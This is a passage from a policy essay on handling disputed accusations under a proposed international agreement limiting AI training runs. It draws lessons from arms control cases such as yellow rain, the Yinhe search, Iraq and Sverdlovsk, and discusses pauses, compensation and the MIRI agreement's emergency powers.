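2. Investigate the suspicious site, company or staff more closely, for example by sampling more chips or interviewing more people. The extra cost also gives operators a reason to keep good records.
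3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. An automatic test that usually reports only whether a party has complied could release more detail. More people could read the declarations, starting with the accused party's own employees and ending, if necessary, with foreign inspectors reading its code.
4. Demand a precautionary pause, with some or all of the accused party's AI chips switched off during the investigation.
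5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

Clarification, closer investigation and more intrusive methods gather evidence that can raise or lower the probability of a violation. A pause gathers no evidence, but it makes waiting less risky because a suspected run on those chips cannot continue while the council deliberates. It would not affect a site that nobody has found. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 50,000 chips for 30 days would cost $72 million, a large cost to impose on an innocent operator. Northland could also raise one doubt after another to keep a competitor's chips idle. An agreement could limit each pause to a few weeks and make the accuser pay if the suspicion proved unfounded.

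Partial penalties are the most questionable response, since they punish a party that the council has not found guilty. Baker and colleagues want them to deter governments from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. Suppose Southland has five unexplained incidents, each with a 40 per cent chance of being a breach. If the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one was a breach is 92 per cent, although no single case would meet even a 50 per cent threshold. But if careless record-keeping could explain all five, the chance might be close to 40 per cent. A council could respond to an unexplained pattern with tighter monitoring, which would harm an innocent party less than a penalty would.

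### Grades or a single verdict

Nuclear inspectors already grade their conclusions. If a state has both a standard safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use (UNIDIR, 2020). The agency can also stop drawing this conclusion without accusing the state of anything. In 2019 it could no longer draw it for one state that had previously qualified, according to the summary of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), which does not name the state.

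The International Atomic Energy Agency used two grades of certainty for Syria in 2011. It judged that the destroyed building at Dair Alzour was "very likely" a reactor. According to a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, it described Syria's account of undeclared uranium work connected with a small research reactor as "not inconsistent with" inspectors' findings, and returned the matter to routine inspections. A yes-or-no system would have had to treat both as violations or drop one of them.

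Grades have disadvantages too. "Not inconsistent with" can mean that the evidence supports the state's account or only that it doesn't contradict that account, and each government can choose the reading it prefers. A middle grade also lets a council avoid a hard vote, as the IAEA Board did when it expressed "serious concern" about South Korea and stopped there. An accused country may live comfortably with "unresolved" for years, while its enemies treat the word as proof of guilt.

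A single verdict is useful because other rules can depend on it. Under the IAEA Statute, a finding of noncompliance leads to a report to the Security Council, and a government that wants to impose sanctions needs to know whether the condition for them has been met. For the same reason, *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* argues that the IAEA must be clear about what noncompliance is.

It would probably be best for inspectors to grade the facts and for the council to give the verdict. The OPCW already works partly in this way. Its Fact-Finding Mission can determine that chemical weapons were used or were likely used, and either result allows its attribution team to investigate. An AI agreement could publish a range of probabilities for each grade and specify what each grade triggers, such as a clarification request at 1 per cent and an inspection at 5 per cent. The council would vote only on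 cases above the threshold for a finding.

In Southland's case, the inspectors would report a 70 per cent chance of an undeclared run, and the council would order an inspection and closer monitoring without declaring a breach.

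## What happens when an accusation is wrong or made in bad faith?

Governments that wrongly accuse others of breaking an agreement seldom apologise, and no arms control treaty has yet led to a penalty for a wrong accusation. The accusation first harms the accused country, through searches, sanctions or, in Iraq's case, an invasion. It can later harm the accuser too, because the accused country can cite the mistake to dismiss the next charge, even if that charge is true. Accusations made in bad faith also make the procedures less useful to honest accusers.

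### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with weapons made from trichothecenes, poisons produced by moulds. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Most of the witnesses were refugees from the Hmong, a highland people who had fought for the CIA in Laos. They said that aircraft had dropped a sticky yellow liquid and that people then vomited, bled and died. By American estimates, 260 attacks in Laos had killed at least 6,500 people by the end of 1981 (Tucker, 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). A laboratory in Minnesota had also found three of the poisons on leaves from Cambodia.

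In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined some yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. In November American officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the poison into victims' lungs. One of their analysts called it "a very clever, clever mixture". But a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution found that the pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia, and that no two spots had the same mix. When a group of scientists described the spots to Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, he recognised them as bee droppings. In March 1984 he and two colleagues went to Thailand and watched a swarm, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre.

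One of those colleagues was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, report that laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples and found that every one was mainly pollen. They also describe a Chinese article about villagers in Jiangsu province who had feared the same yellow drops were poison. It was published in 1977, four years before Haig's speech, so this natural explanation was already available to anyone investigating the Hmong reports.

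The chemical evidence was also weak. An American army laboratory found no trichothecenes in more than 80 samples, and Porton Down found none in about 70. Supporters of the charge replied that the poisons could have broken down during months of storage, which was possible. But the early positive results came from samples that refugees handed over without a chain of custody. American interviewers had asked leading questions and let Hmong military leaders choose the witnesses. Tucker cites a later study of 217 interviews in which only five people described all the symptoms Haig had reported.

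The UN General Assembly voted 78 to 17 in December 1980 to investigate the claims, but Laos and Vietnam kept the investigators out. In 1982 the investigators reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor rule them out. The Soviet Union offered a far-fetched theory that American defoliants had caused poisonous mould to spread. The accused governments probably had not used toxins, yet they turned away the people best placed to clear them and gave a bad explanation. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a refusal to admit investigators as evidence of guilt.

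In 2001 Tucker thought the case was still unsolved and that Laos and Vietnam might have used some other chemical. Meselson and Robinson drew on declassified American documents and found nothing that could be explained only by chemical weapons other than riot-control agents. They had been parties to the dispute since the 1980s, but the physical evidence supports them.

The US government never withdrew the yellow rain charge. President Reagan included it in his first report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance in 1984, and the administration was still repeating it in 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*). The same series of reports also contained the accusation about the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was true. Foreign readers without access to American intelligence had no easy way to tell which charge to believe.

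### The ship and the tunnel

Two mistaken American accusations in the 1990s were settled quickly because inspectors could look inside the suspected place. In July 1993 the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* left for the Persian Gulf, and American intelligence agencies believed it was carrying two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. John Tkacik, then the State Department's senior intelligence analyst on China, recalled in an oral history that officials thought this information was "solid gold". According to *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), officials waited until the ship had left Chinese ports before telling Beijing, so that nobody could remove the evidence.

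China denied the charge and publicised the dispute. American warships and aircraft followed the ship while diplomats looked for a Gulf port that would let it dock. Saudi officials finally led an inspection at Dammam, with American experts present. The container the Americans most wanted to see held toys and ballpoint pens. None of the ship's 600 containers held the chemicals, as the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported.

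The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and said its information had come from credible sources. Some officials privately maintained that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way. Either is hard to rule out at sea, but according to Tkacik, American military attachés had watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in Jakarta. He never learned whether China had set a trap or the intelligence was simply wrong.

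China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. It also used the mistake to attack recent American sanctions over the sale of M-11 missile parts to Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Chinese officials argued that if American intelligence had been wrong about the ship, it could also be wrong about the missiles. The missile accusation was probably right, since American intelligence agencies later stated publicly that Pakistan had M-11s from China. Tkacik said in 2001 that Chinese officials had cited the *Yinhe* ever since as a reason not to listen.

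The second mistake concerned a tunnel near Kumchang-ri, in North Korea. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. American satellites had photographed the digging since 1989. The army unit that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working there, and nearby dams and a pipeline looked like part of a reactor's cooling system, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. North Korea first said that the site was for storing food, and later that the tunnel had a national security purpose but was not nuclear.

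The suspicion became public in 1998, and Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil. North Korea asked for $300 million to let Americans see the site. In March 1999 it instead accepted a project to help its farmers grow potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. Washington insisted that its food aid to North Korea, 600,000 tons that year, was purely humanitarian, but critics saw it as payment for access. The potato project's first harvest was about 3,000 tonnes, mostly in poor condition, compared with a potential 8,400 to 12,600, according to the GAO's *Foreign Assistance*, an audit for Congress.

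Fourteen American specialists went to the North Korean site at Kumchangni in May 1999 and spent two days underground. They measured and filmed every tunnel, and found bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. In a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the State Department concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor, although the site could hold one after substantial changes.

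Sceptics pointed to satellite pictures of extra vehicles and people at the site before the visit, which suggested that North Korea had moved equipment out. The department's spokesman, James Rubin, replied that construction was not far enough along for nuclear equipment to have arrived. The right to return did more than his reply to address the doubt, because a second American team found the tunnels unchanged and still empty in May 2000 (U.S. Department of State, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

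After inspectors cleared one suspect tunnel in North Korea, the country's news agency claimed the visit had shown "nuclear suspicion" to be "totally unfounded", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). In the same period, North Korea was buying equipment to enrich uranium elsewhere, which would have broken its wider promises. An AI agreement should therefore require inspectors to state exactly what they have cleared, such as a particular building on a particular date.

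### Iraq

In 2002 and 2003 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of keeping chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their nuclear case included documents about a uranium purchase from Niger, and aluminium tubes that American analysts thought were for enrichment machines. Inspectors returned in November 2002. In January 2003 IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that his staff needed a few more months to give "credible assurance" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003).

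On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei reported that the Niger documents were "in fact not authentic". The IAEA had established this soon after the Americans handed them over. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. After 218 inspections, his staff had found no plausible sign that Iraq's nuclear programme had restarted, Dawn reported. ElBaradei also said the evidence suggested that the aluminium tubes were for ordinary rockets.

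Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspections, was more guarded. PBS (2003) reported that he told the Council Iraq was cooperating faster, but that it was hard to interview Iraqi scientists free from pressure. He expected the remaining work to take months. The invasion began 13 days after his briefing.

American teams then searched the country freely for more than a year and found no stockpiles. In 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it had never declared to inspectors. It could not document what it had done, so questions remained that even an honest answer might not have settled. In 2005 a presidential commission found the intelligence community "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", the Arms Control Association reported. According to Salon (2005), the commission blamed poor intelligence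 collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much rested on assumptions. Violence killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians in the years after the invasion.

The inspectors' provisional results were correct, but the two governments did not have to wait for the final ones. An AI agreement could forbid any penalty based on an accusation while inspectors are working and the accused country is letting them in. The ban could last at most perhaps 60 days, so that a guilty country could not drag out the process.

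### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The American errors began with evidence that analysts believed, but most governments and specialists think Russia's accusation of 2022 did not. Days after invading Ukraine that February, Russia claimed that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American money.

The United States did have a programme in Ukraine, through which its Defense Department had since 2005 helped to secure dangerous microbes left over from the Soviet period, improve disease monitoring, and support 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic centres. Russia published documents from this work, including lists of microbe samples that Ukrainian laboratories had destroyed after the invasion. Russian biologists who read the lists pointed out that the strains were common in public health work. Destroying samples was also a sensible precaution in a war zone.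 In March 2022 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, an accuser can take two steps, and no inspectors check the evidence before either one. Article V requires members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. In 1991 the members agreed that any of them could call a formal consultative meeting, which must open within 60 days of the request. Article VI lets a member that finds another in breach complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", and members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

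At the end of June 2022, Russia asked for an Article V meeting. Members met in Geneva on 26 August and again from 5 to 9 September. Russia put its questions to the United States and Ukraine, which answered them in detail. One of Russia's exhibits was an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes. A patent is not evidence that anyone has built the device, and this one had no connection with Ukraine. The meeting ended without agreement on whether the answers had settled the matter.

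In October Russia became the first member to use Article VI. It proposed that the Security Council set up a commission of its fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

The vote did not prove the claim false, because the United States was the accused and could have blocked any resolution. But Russia's evidence was weak, because its documents described ordinary laboratories. Its counter-accusations over the INF Treaty had at least concerned real American equipment and a real question of definition. Russia had also made similar claims before. In 2018 it accused the United States of running biological weapons work at a laboratory in Georgia, and it kept making the charge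 after Georgia let experts from 17 countries tour the building that November. In the 1980s Soviet intelligence had spread the story that the American military created the AIDS virus.

Cuba had used the Article V procedure in 1997, in a less clear-cut case. It said that in October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner had seen an American government crop-dusting plane release a mist about seven times as the plane crossed the island. Two months later a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, appeared in potato fields in the province where the crew reported the mist. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make sure the airliner's crew saw him.

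The two sides agreed that the plane had released something, which gave the Cuban complaint a firmer basis than Russia's. But the insect had already spread to Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, so it could easily have reached Cuba on the wind or in cargo. Members met for three days in August 1997 and asked a British diplomat to collect written opinions. Most of the governments that replied saw no link between the flight and the insects. The diplomat reported in December that the subject was too complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a definitive conclusion.

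Cuba may have been sincerely misled by a coincidence, whereas Russia very probably was not. The procedure produced almost the same result for both, because it included no way to find an accusation unfounded. A government acting in bad faith therefore gains a hearing and an inconclusive report, and can tell its public that the accused never answered.

### An accusation that was true

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. The United States suspected that the bacteria had escaped from a military laboratory and raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union answered that people had caught the disease by eating or handling meat from infected animals. Anthrax can spread this way, and the region had a history of the disease in livestock.

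Nobody had a right to inspect the laboratory. Meselson, who had helped explain yellow rain, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and found their explanation plausible. In 1988 some of those doctors toured the United States to present it. Scientists who had just seen the US government's yellow rain accusation fail had good reason to distrust another charge of Soviet germ warfare, and the Soviet Union benefited from their distrust.

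In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city that year and traced where victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most of those it could trace had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that victims had breathed in the bacteria. Meselson and his colleagues published these results in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

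Wasil and colleagues note that the convention failed to detect the larger Soviet programme, which came to light through defectors. If an AI agreement lacked inspections, a true accusation about a training run might likewise go unconfirmed until someone defected or the government changed, and the model could be obsolete long before then.

### What protects the accused?

Treaties discourage abusive requests mainly through the threat of penalties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can consider whether a member that abused its right to a challenge inspection should pay some of the cost. The nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, goes further. If its council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it may:

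- charge the accuser for the preparations
- suspend its right to request inspections
- suspend its right to sit on the council.

No council has imposed any of these penalties. They also require a decision that the accuser acted in bad faith, which its allies on the council would resist. Charging the accuser for every inspection that finds nothing would be simpler, but it would punish honest mistakes. The test in the previous section would produce about ten or eleven false alarms for each real one. If every inspection halted 50,000 chips for 84 hours at a cost of $8.4 million, an accuser would pay nearly $90 million for each violation it found, and would soon stop requesting inspections.

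A better arrangement would compensate cleared operators from a fund that all members pay into, and reserve penalties for accusers who fabricated evidence or repeated a charge that inspectors had already disproved. An accuser would still pay for a long pause if the accusation proved unfounded.

*Disclosure* allows others to find errors before anyone acts on them. The IAEA identified the Niger letters as forgeries as soon as it could read them, while the yellow rain accusation lasted partly because officials said that the best evidence was secret. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, after a single soil sample appeared to contain an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The strike came before any outsider could test the sample, and Tucker notes that no neutral laboratory had confirmed the result and nobody had tested comparison samples.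 The factory's owner sued, and in 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the decision to strike a political matter that judges could not review.

Disclosing evidence can reveal how an agency obtained it. Tucker suggests that evidence making a breach more likely than not would justify a public expression of concern or a request for an inspection, while only something near criminal proof would justify sanctions. An accuser that wanted sanctions would then have to show its evidence to somebody, which for AI could be a few security-cleared experts from neutral countries.

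A *right of reply* is most useful when the accused can answer specific claims. The United States and Ukraine did so in Geneva in 2022, and their answers probably helped to persuade ten Security Council members to abstain. The answers would have helped more if the meeting had been required to publish each question and answer with an expert's assessment. A deadline for the accuser would also help. If Northland had to withdraw its charge or support it with new evidence within 30 days of Southland's reply, an unsupported charge could not stay on the record for years.

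Inspection cleared the accused in the ship and tunnel cases because each accusation named a place and a thing. No visit could disprove a claim such as "Southland is secretly building superintelligence", so accusers should have to name a site, a period and a rough number of FLOP. Southland could answer a charge that specific by having a neutral team count its chips and re-run parts of its declared work in a sealed facility. If it had kept its logs, the answer could be conclusive, or nearly so.

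Two dangers are greater for AI than for chemicals. A country could use a false accusation to get into a rival's data centre, and what inspectors saw there could be worth far more than the penalty for abuse. Managed access and neutral inspectors would reduce that gain. Digital records are also easy to forge. The Niger letters had obvious mistakes, but a competent forger could produce chip logs without any. If operators had deposited fingerprints of their logs in advance, the innocent would be protected because a forged log would not match.

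### Six Chinese AI companies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers) in a joint advisory. It was the US government's most detailed accusation yet about the development of Chinese AI. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted abilities from American models since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, according to the Associated Press (2026).

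The agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. Moonshot, for example, had allegedly used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The agencies said the companies disguised their requests and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. CyberScoop reports that the agencies put the scale at billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) across millions of exchanges. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained its R1 model with very little computing.

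The accusation had built up over two years. Microsoft researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own allegations early in 2026, and in April the White House accused China of industrial-scale campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Several sources made similar allegations, but most of them are American companies that compete with the accused, and each company holds the records of its own customers. Outsiders cannot check the agencies' description of the traffic against the traffic itself.

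China replied the next day. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry called the charges smears and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

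The two replies are hard to reconcile. If distillation is normal and everybody does it, the ministry has no reason to deny that Chinese companies do it too, and its statement did not deny it. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry did not answer the allegations about particular companies or the account of how they disguised their requests. The commerce ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, did not address them either. By 10 September none of the companies was publicly known to have answered the allegations. The central claim, that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, is probably true. It is much less certain that distillation was the core of their development, as the agencies wrote, because that depends on how much each company relied on American models' answers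 rather than its own research.

Distillation breaks no treaty. It usually breaks the terms that customers accept when they sign up, but that is a matter between companies. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit, and that American companies had therefore preferred lobbying to suing. No international body has authority to hear the American accusation or the Chinese counter-accusation about American companies.

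If both sides wanted a neutral panel, it could test the accusation by searching Moonshot's training data for suspicious exchanges from Anthropic's records, inside a facility that released only the number of matches. Many matches would support the accusation, but few matches would be weaker evidence against it, since a company can reword answers before using them. China's commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" and referred to the planned dialogue between the two governments, but that dialogue has no power to demand records.

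Under an agreement that restricted distillation, much of the evidence would be in the customer records of Northland's companies, and Southland would have to ask to see them.

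## How long may a dispute last, and how is a finding closed?

Arms control treaties usually set deadlines for replies and inspections but not for the final decision, so a dispute can last as long as governments let it. The IAEA's findings on Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria took between three months and six years, and its Board took another 15 years to close the one on Syria. A large AI training run takes weeks or months, so an agreement that limits such runs needs rules for what happens to a run during a dispute.

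### Slower than the run

Each nuclear case in the table begins when the IAEA first had specific grounds for suspicion, except North Korea's, which begins when the country's safeguards agreement took effect. The training times assume H200-class chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, except for DeepSeek-V3, whose time comes from the chip-hours DeepSeek published.

| | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
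| Libya | Announcement of its weapons programme, December 2003 | Finding, March 2004 | Under 3 months |
| North Korea | Start of safeguards, April 1992 | Finding, April 1993 | Just under 12 months |
| Iran, first case | News of the Natanz plant, August 2002 | Finding, September 2005 | 3 years 1 month |
| Syria | American photographs, April 2008 | Finding, June 2011 | 3 years 2 months |
| Iran, second case | Uranium particles at undeclared places, 2019 | Finding, June 2025 | About 6 years |
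| Run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 50,000 chips | Start | End | 14 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2,048 chips | Start | End | About 57 days |
| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 chips | Start | End | 58 days |
| MIRI agreement, acknowledgement | Complaint | Reply | 36 hours |
| MIRI agreement, explanation | Complaint | Reply | 5 days |
| MIRI agreement, inspection | Council's call | Access | 24 hours |
| MIRI agreement, ruling | Complaint | Decision | No limit |

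Libya's case was quick because its government had confessed. Much of the delay in the other cases came from diplomacy or uncooperative governments, and an AI agreement would face both.

Suppose Northland notices a run in Southland on its first day, and everyone keeps to the MIRI agreement's deadlines. Southland takes its full five days to explain, the Council calls for an inspection at once, and Southland opens the site 24 hours later. The inspectors then work for 84 hours, the limit under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They finish about ten days after the complaint, before the Council has discussed anything. The agreement's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which 2,900 chips can reach in ten days, so any larger site would already have crossed it.

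With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same procedure would be fast enough for any site with fewer than about 290,000 chips. With the lower limit, sites with 3,000 to 10,000 chips are the hardest to deal with, because they can finish a forbidden run in three to ten days and are probably too small for outsiders to find in satellite images.

A finding can still come in time if it concerns the preparations for the run. Under the MIRI agreement, parties must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and must update their registers of chip clusters every 90 days. Building a cluster of several thousand chips takes much longer than ten days. If Southland built one secretly, it would break these rules well before the run began, and the inspectors would only have to show that the chips were there.

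A ruling is much less useful once the training run is over. The 73 tonnes of uranium metal that Assad's government had hidden were still in Syria when his successors declared them, and they are now under IAEA supervision. Model weights, by contrast, are very easy to copy, so an operator that deletes them on the Council's orders can keep another copy elsewhere. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so their proposed agreement limits further training of those models instead.

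A late ruling can still limit how widely Southland uses the model, because serving many users takes many chips and the Council can require a party to give up hardware. But monitoring what people do with a dangerous model would be more intrusive than monitoring training. The ruling might also deter the next run, though it would become less useful with each year of delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, unless the agreement's limits on research slowed it, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of a six-year dispute would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ at the end, and anyone may do a run of that size without asking permission.

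### Freezing the situation

Pausing a training run does little technical damage if inspectors handle it properly. Developers save copies of a model throughout training to recover from hardware failures, and a paused run can restart from the latest copy. Inspectors should have the operator save a copy of the model and the logs before the chips lose power.

They could then seal the server cabinets. The seals would show whether anyone had opened a cabinet, though they couldn't prevent it. A government that wanted to restart a disputed run would have to remove the seals openly, as North Korea did with the IAEA's seals in 2002. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, the agency has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras in nuclear facilities worldwide.

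A site could also keep working under restrictions. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users does. Article VII of the MIRI agreement lets the Technical Body limit the bandwidth between chips, the chips' speed and the number formats they use. If inspectors replaced Southland's fast cables with slow ones, the site could keep serving customers but would struggle to train a large model. This would work less well against training on scored tasks, which looks much like answering users.

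Extra monitoring may be enough when a run is far from the limit. If a declared run on 50,000 chips has reached 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁶, the run needs another 46 days to cross the limit. Inspectors with their own power meter at the site could wait several weeks before they had to stop the run.

The International Court of Justice can order *provisional measures*, which are temporary steps that protect the rights of both sides until it gives judgment. An applicant can get them without proving its case, but it has to show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that those rights could be irreparably harmed before the judgment.

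The Court can act within a day. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The Court ordered a delay the next day, but Arizona executed him anyway. In 2001 the Court ruled that such orders are binding.

In the closest precedent in arms control, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice in 1973 to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. About six weeks later, the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and went on testing that summer. In December 1974 the Court ended both cases without deciding whether the tests were lawful, because France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

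A forbidden model that its owner could copy in minutes would be a strong example of irreparable harm. But China does not accept the Court's general jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s. The Court could act in a dispute between them only if the AI agreement gave it that power, and the MIRI agreement does not.

### The MIRI agreement's emergency powers

Under Article IV of the MIRI agreement, the Technical Body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the Technical Body thinks it is safe to continue, and it doesn't require an accusation from any government or a finding by the Council.

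This power covers only monitored runs, and its use depends on what the model can do, so a suspicion that Southland had lied about the size of a run might not be enough. Article IV relies on each party to report and halt any run above the limit that it discovers, but a government that had ordered such a run itself would be unlikely to report it. Once halted, a run above the limit can restart only with the Technical Body's approval.

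Southland could also use its Council veto to cancel a pause on its own run. Northland's inspectors would have approved the run before it started, but no clause lets them withdraw that approval once the run is under way. Adding such a clause would give each side a pause that the other could not veto.

Under the second emergency power, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, which requires the consent of both the United States and China.

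The drafters probably had scientific surprises in mind, such as a discovery that made small runs dangerous. The Director-General could also use the power to halt a disputed run, by lowering the limit far enough to clearly forbid it. Thirty days would leave time for the ten-day procedure described above. But the new limit would apply to everyone, so it would also halt the runs of operators nobody suspected. It would have no bearing on whether Southland had broken the old limit.

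It is also unclear whether Southland could veto the change during the first 30 days. The emergency clause mentions the veto only for the period after day 30, but another clause gives each member a veto over all the Technical Body's decisions. If the general veto applies from the first day, Southland can cancel the measure at once. If it does not, Southland only has to delay the investigation for a month, after which it can use its veto. An amendment could specify when the veto begins, and could also extend the freeze by one day for each day the accused country kept inspectors waiting.

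### Who pays if the run was lawful?

The MIRI agreement has no clause compensating an operator whose paused run proves lawful, so the operator would bear the loss. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement is only slightly more generous: each side pays its own costs, and the agency reimburses extraordinary expenses only if it agreed to do so in advance.

A 30-day pause on 50,000 chips would cost a company $72 million in idle hardware. The delay might cost it even more, and a competitor in the accusing country would gain a month. National courts have long dealt with a similar problem. In England, a party seeking a temporary injunction must normally promise to cover the other side's losses if the court should not have granted it. American federal courts usually require a deposit for the same purpose.

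That rule would suit a pause requested by Northland. If the inspectors ordered the pause themselves, the money would have to come from a common budget. Under Article III, the members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget, so the United States and China would pay for mistaken pauses everywhere, and each would have a financial reason to veto pauses. A levy on registered chips would spread the cost more widely. A charge of $72 million, divided among the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips, comes to less than $4 each.

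An operator should get no compensation if its own conduct created the doubt. Southland deleted the logs that would have settled its case, so it should bear its loss even if its chips did run at 30 per cent of full speed.

Money cannot give a company back the month it loses to a pause. Pausing a training run of similar size in the accuser's own country for the same period could remove the accuser's advantage. That would also discourage honest accusations, so it might be best to use it only against governments that repeatedly request pauses.

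### How findings end

The finding against Libya ended because the country corrected its violations. It let American and British teams remove its enrichment equipment and weapon designs, signed an Additional Protocol in March 2004, and gave inspectors wide access. In September 2008, four and a half years after the finding, ElBaradei reported that the issues were no longer outstanding, and the IAEA returned to routine inspections.

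Confidence restored in this way depends on how open the government really was. In 2004 Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared its stocks of mustard gas. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard gas.

The IAEA Board's inquiry into Iran's past weapons research ended by political agreement. Iran and the agency signed a road-map to resolve the remaining questions on 14 July 2015, the day Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers. Iran submitted its written explanations on 15 August, according to Iran Watch. The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* reports that the Board unanimously closed the 12-year inquiry on 15 December.

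IAEA Director General Amano concluded that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device, mostly before 2003, but that the work did not go beyond scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills, according to VOA News' *IAEA Closes Iranian Nuclear Weapons Probe* (2015). The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

The IAEA Board's resolution, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), closes the file on the unusual ground that all the activities in the road-map had taken place on schedule, noting "that this closes the Board's consideration of this item". Iran therefore had to complete the steps, but the Board did not have to accept its answers. *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research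 group, said Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file.

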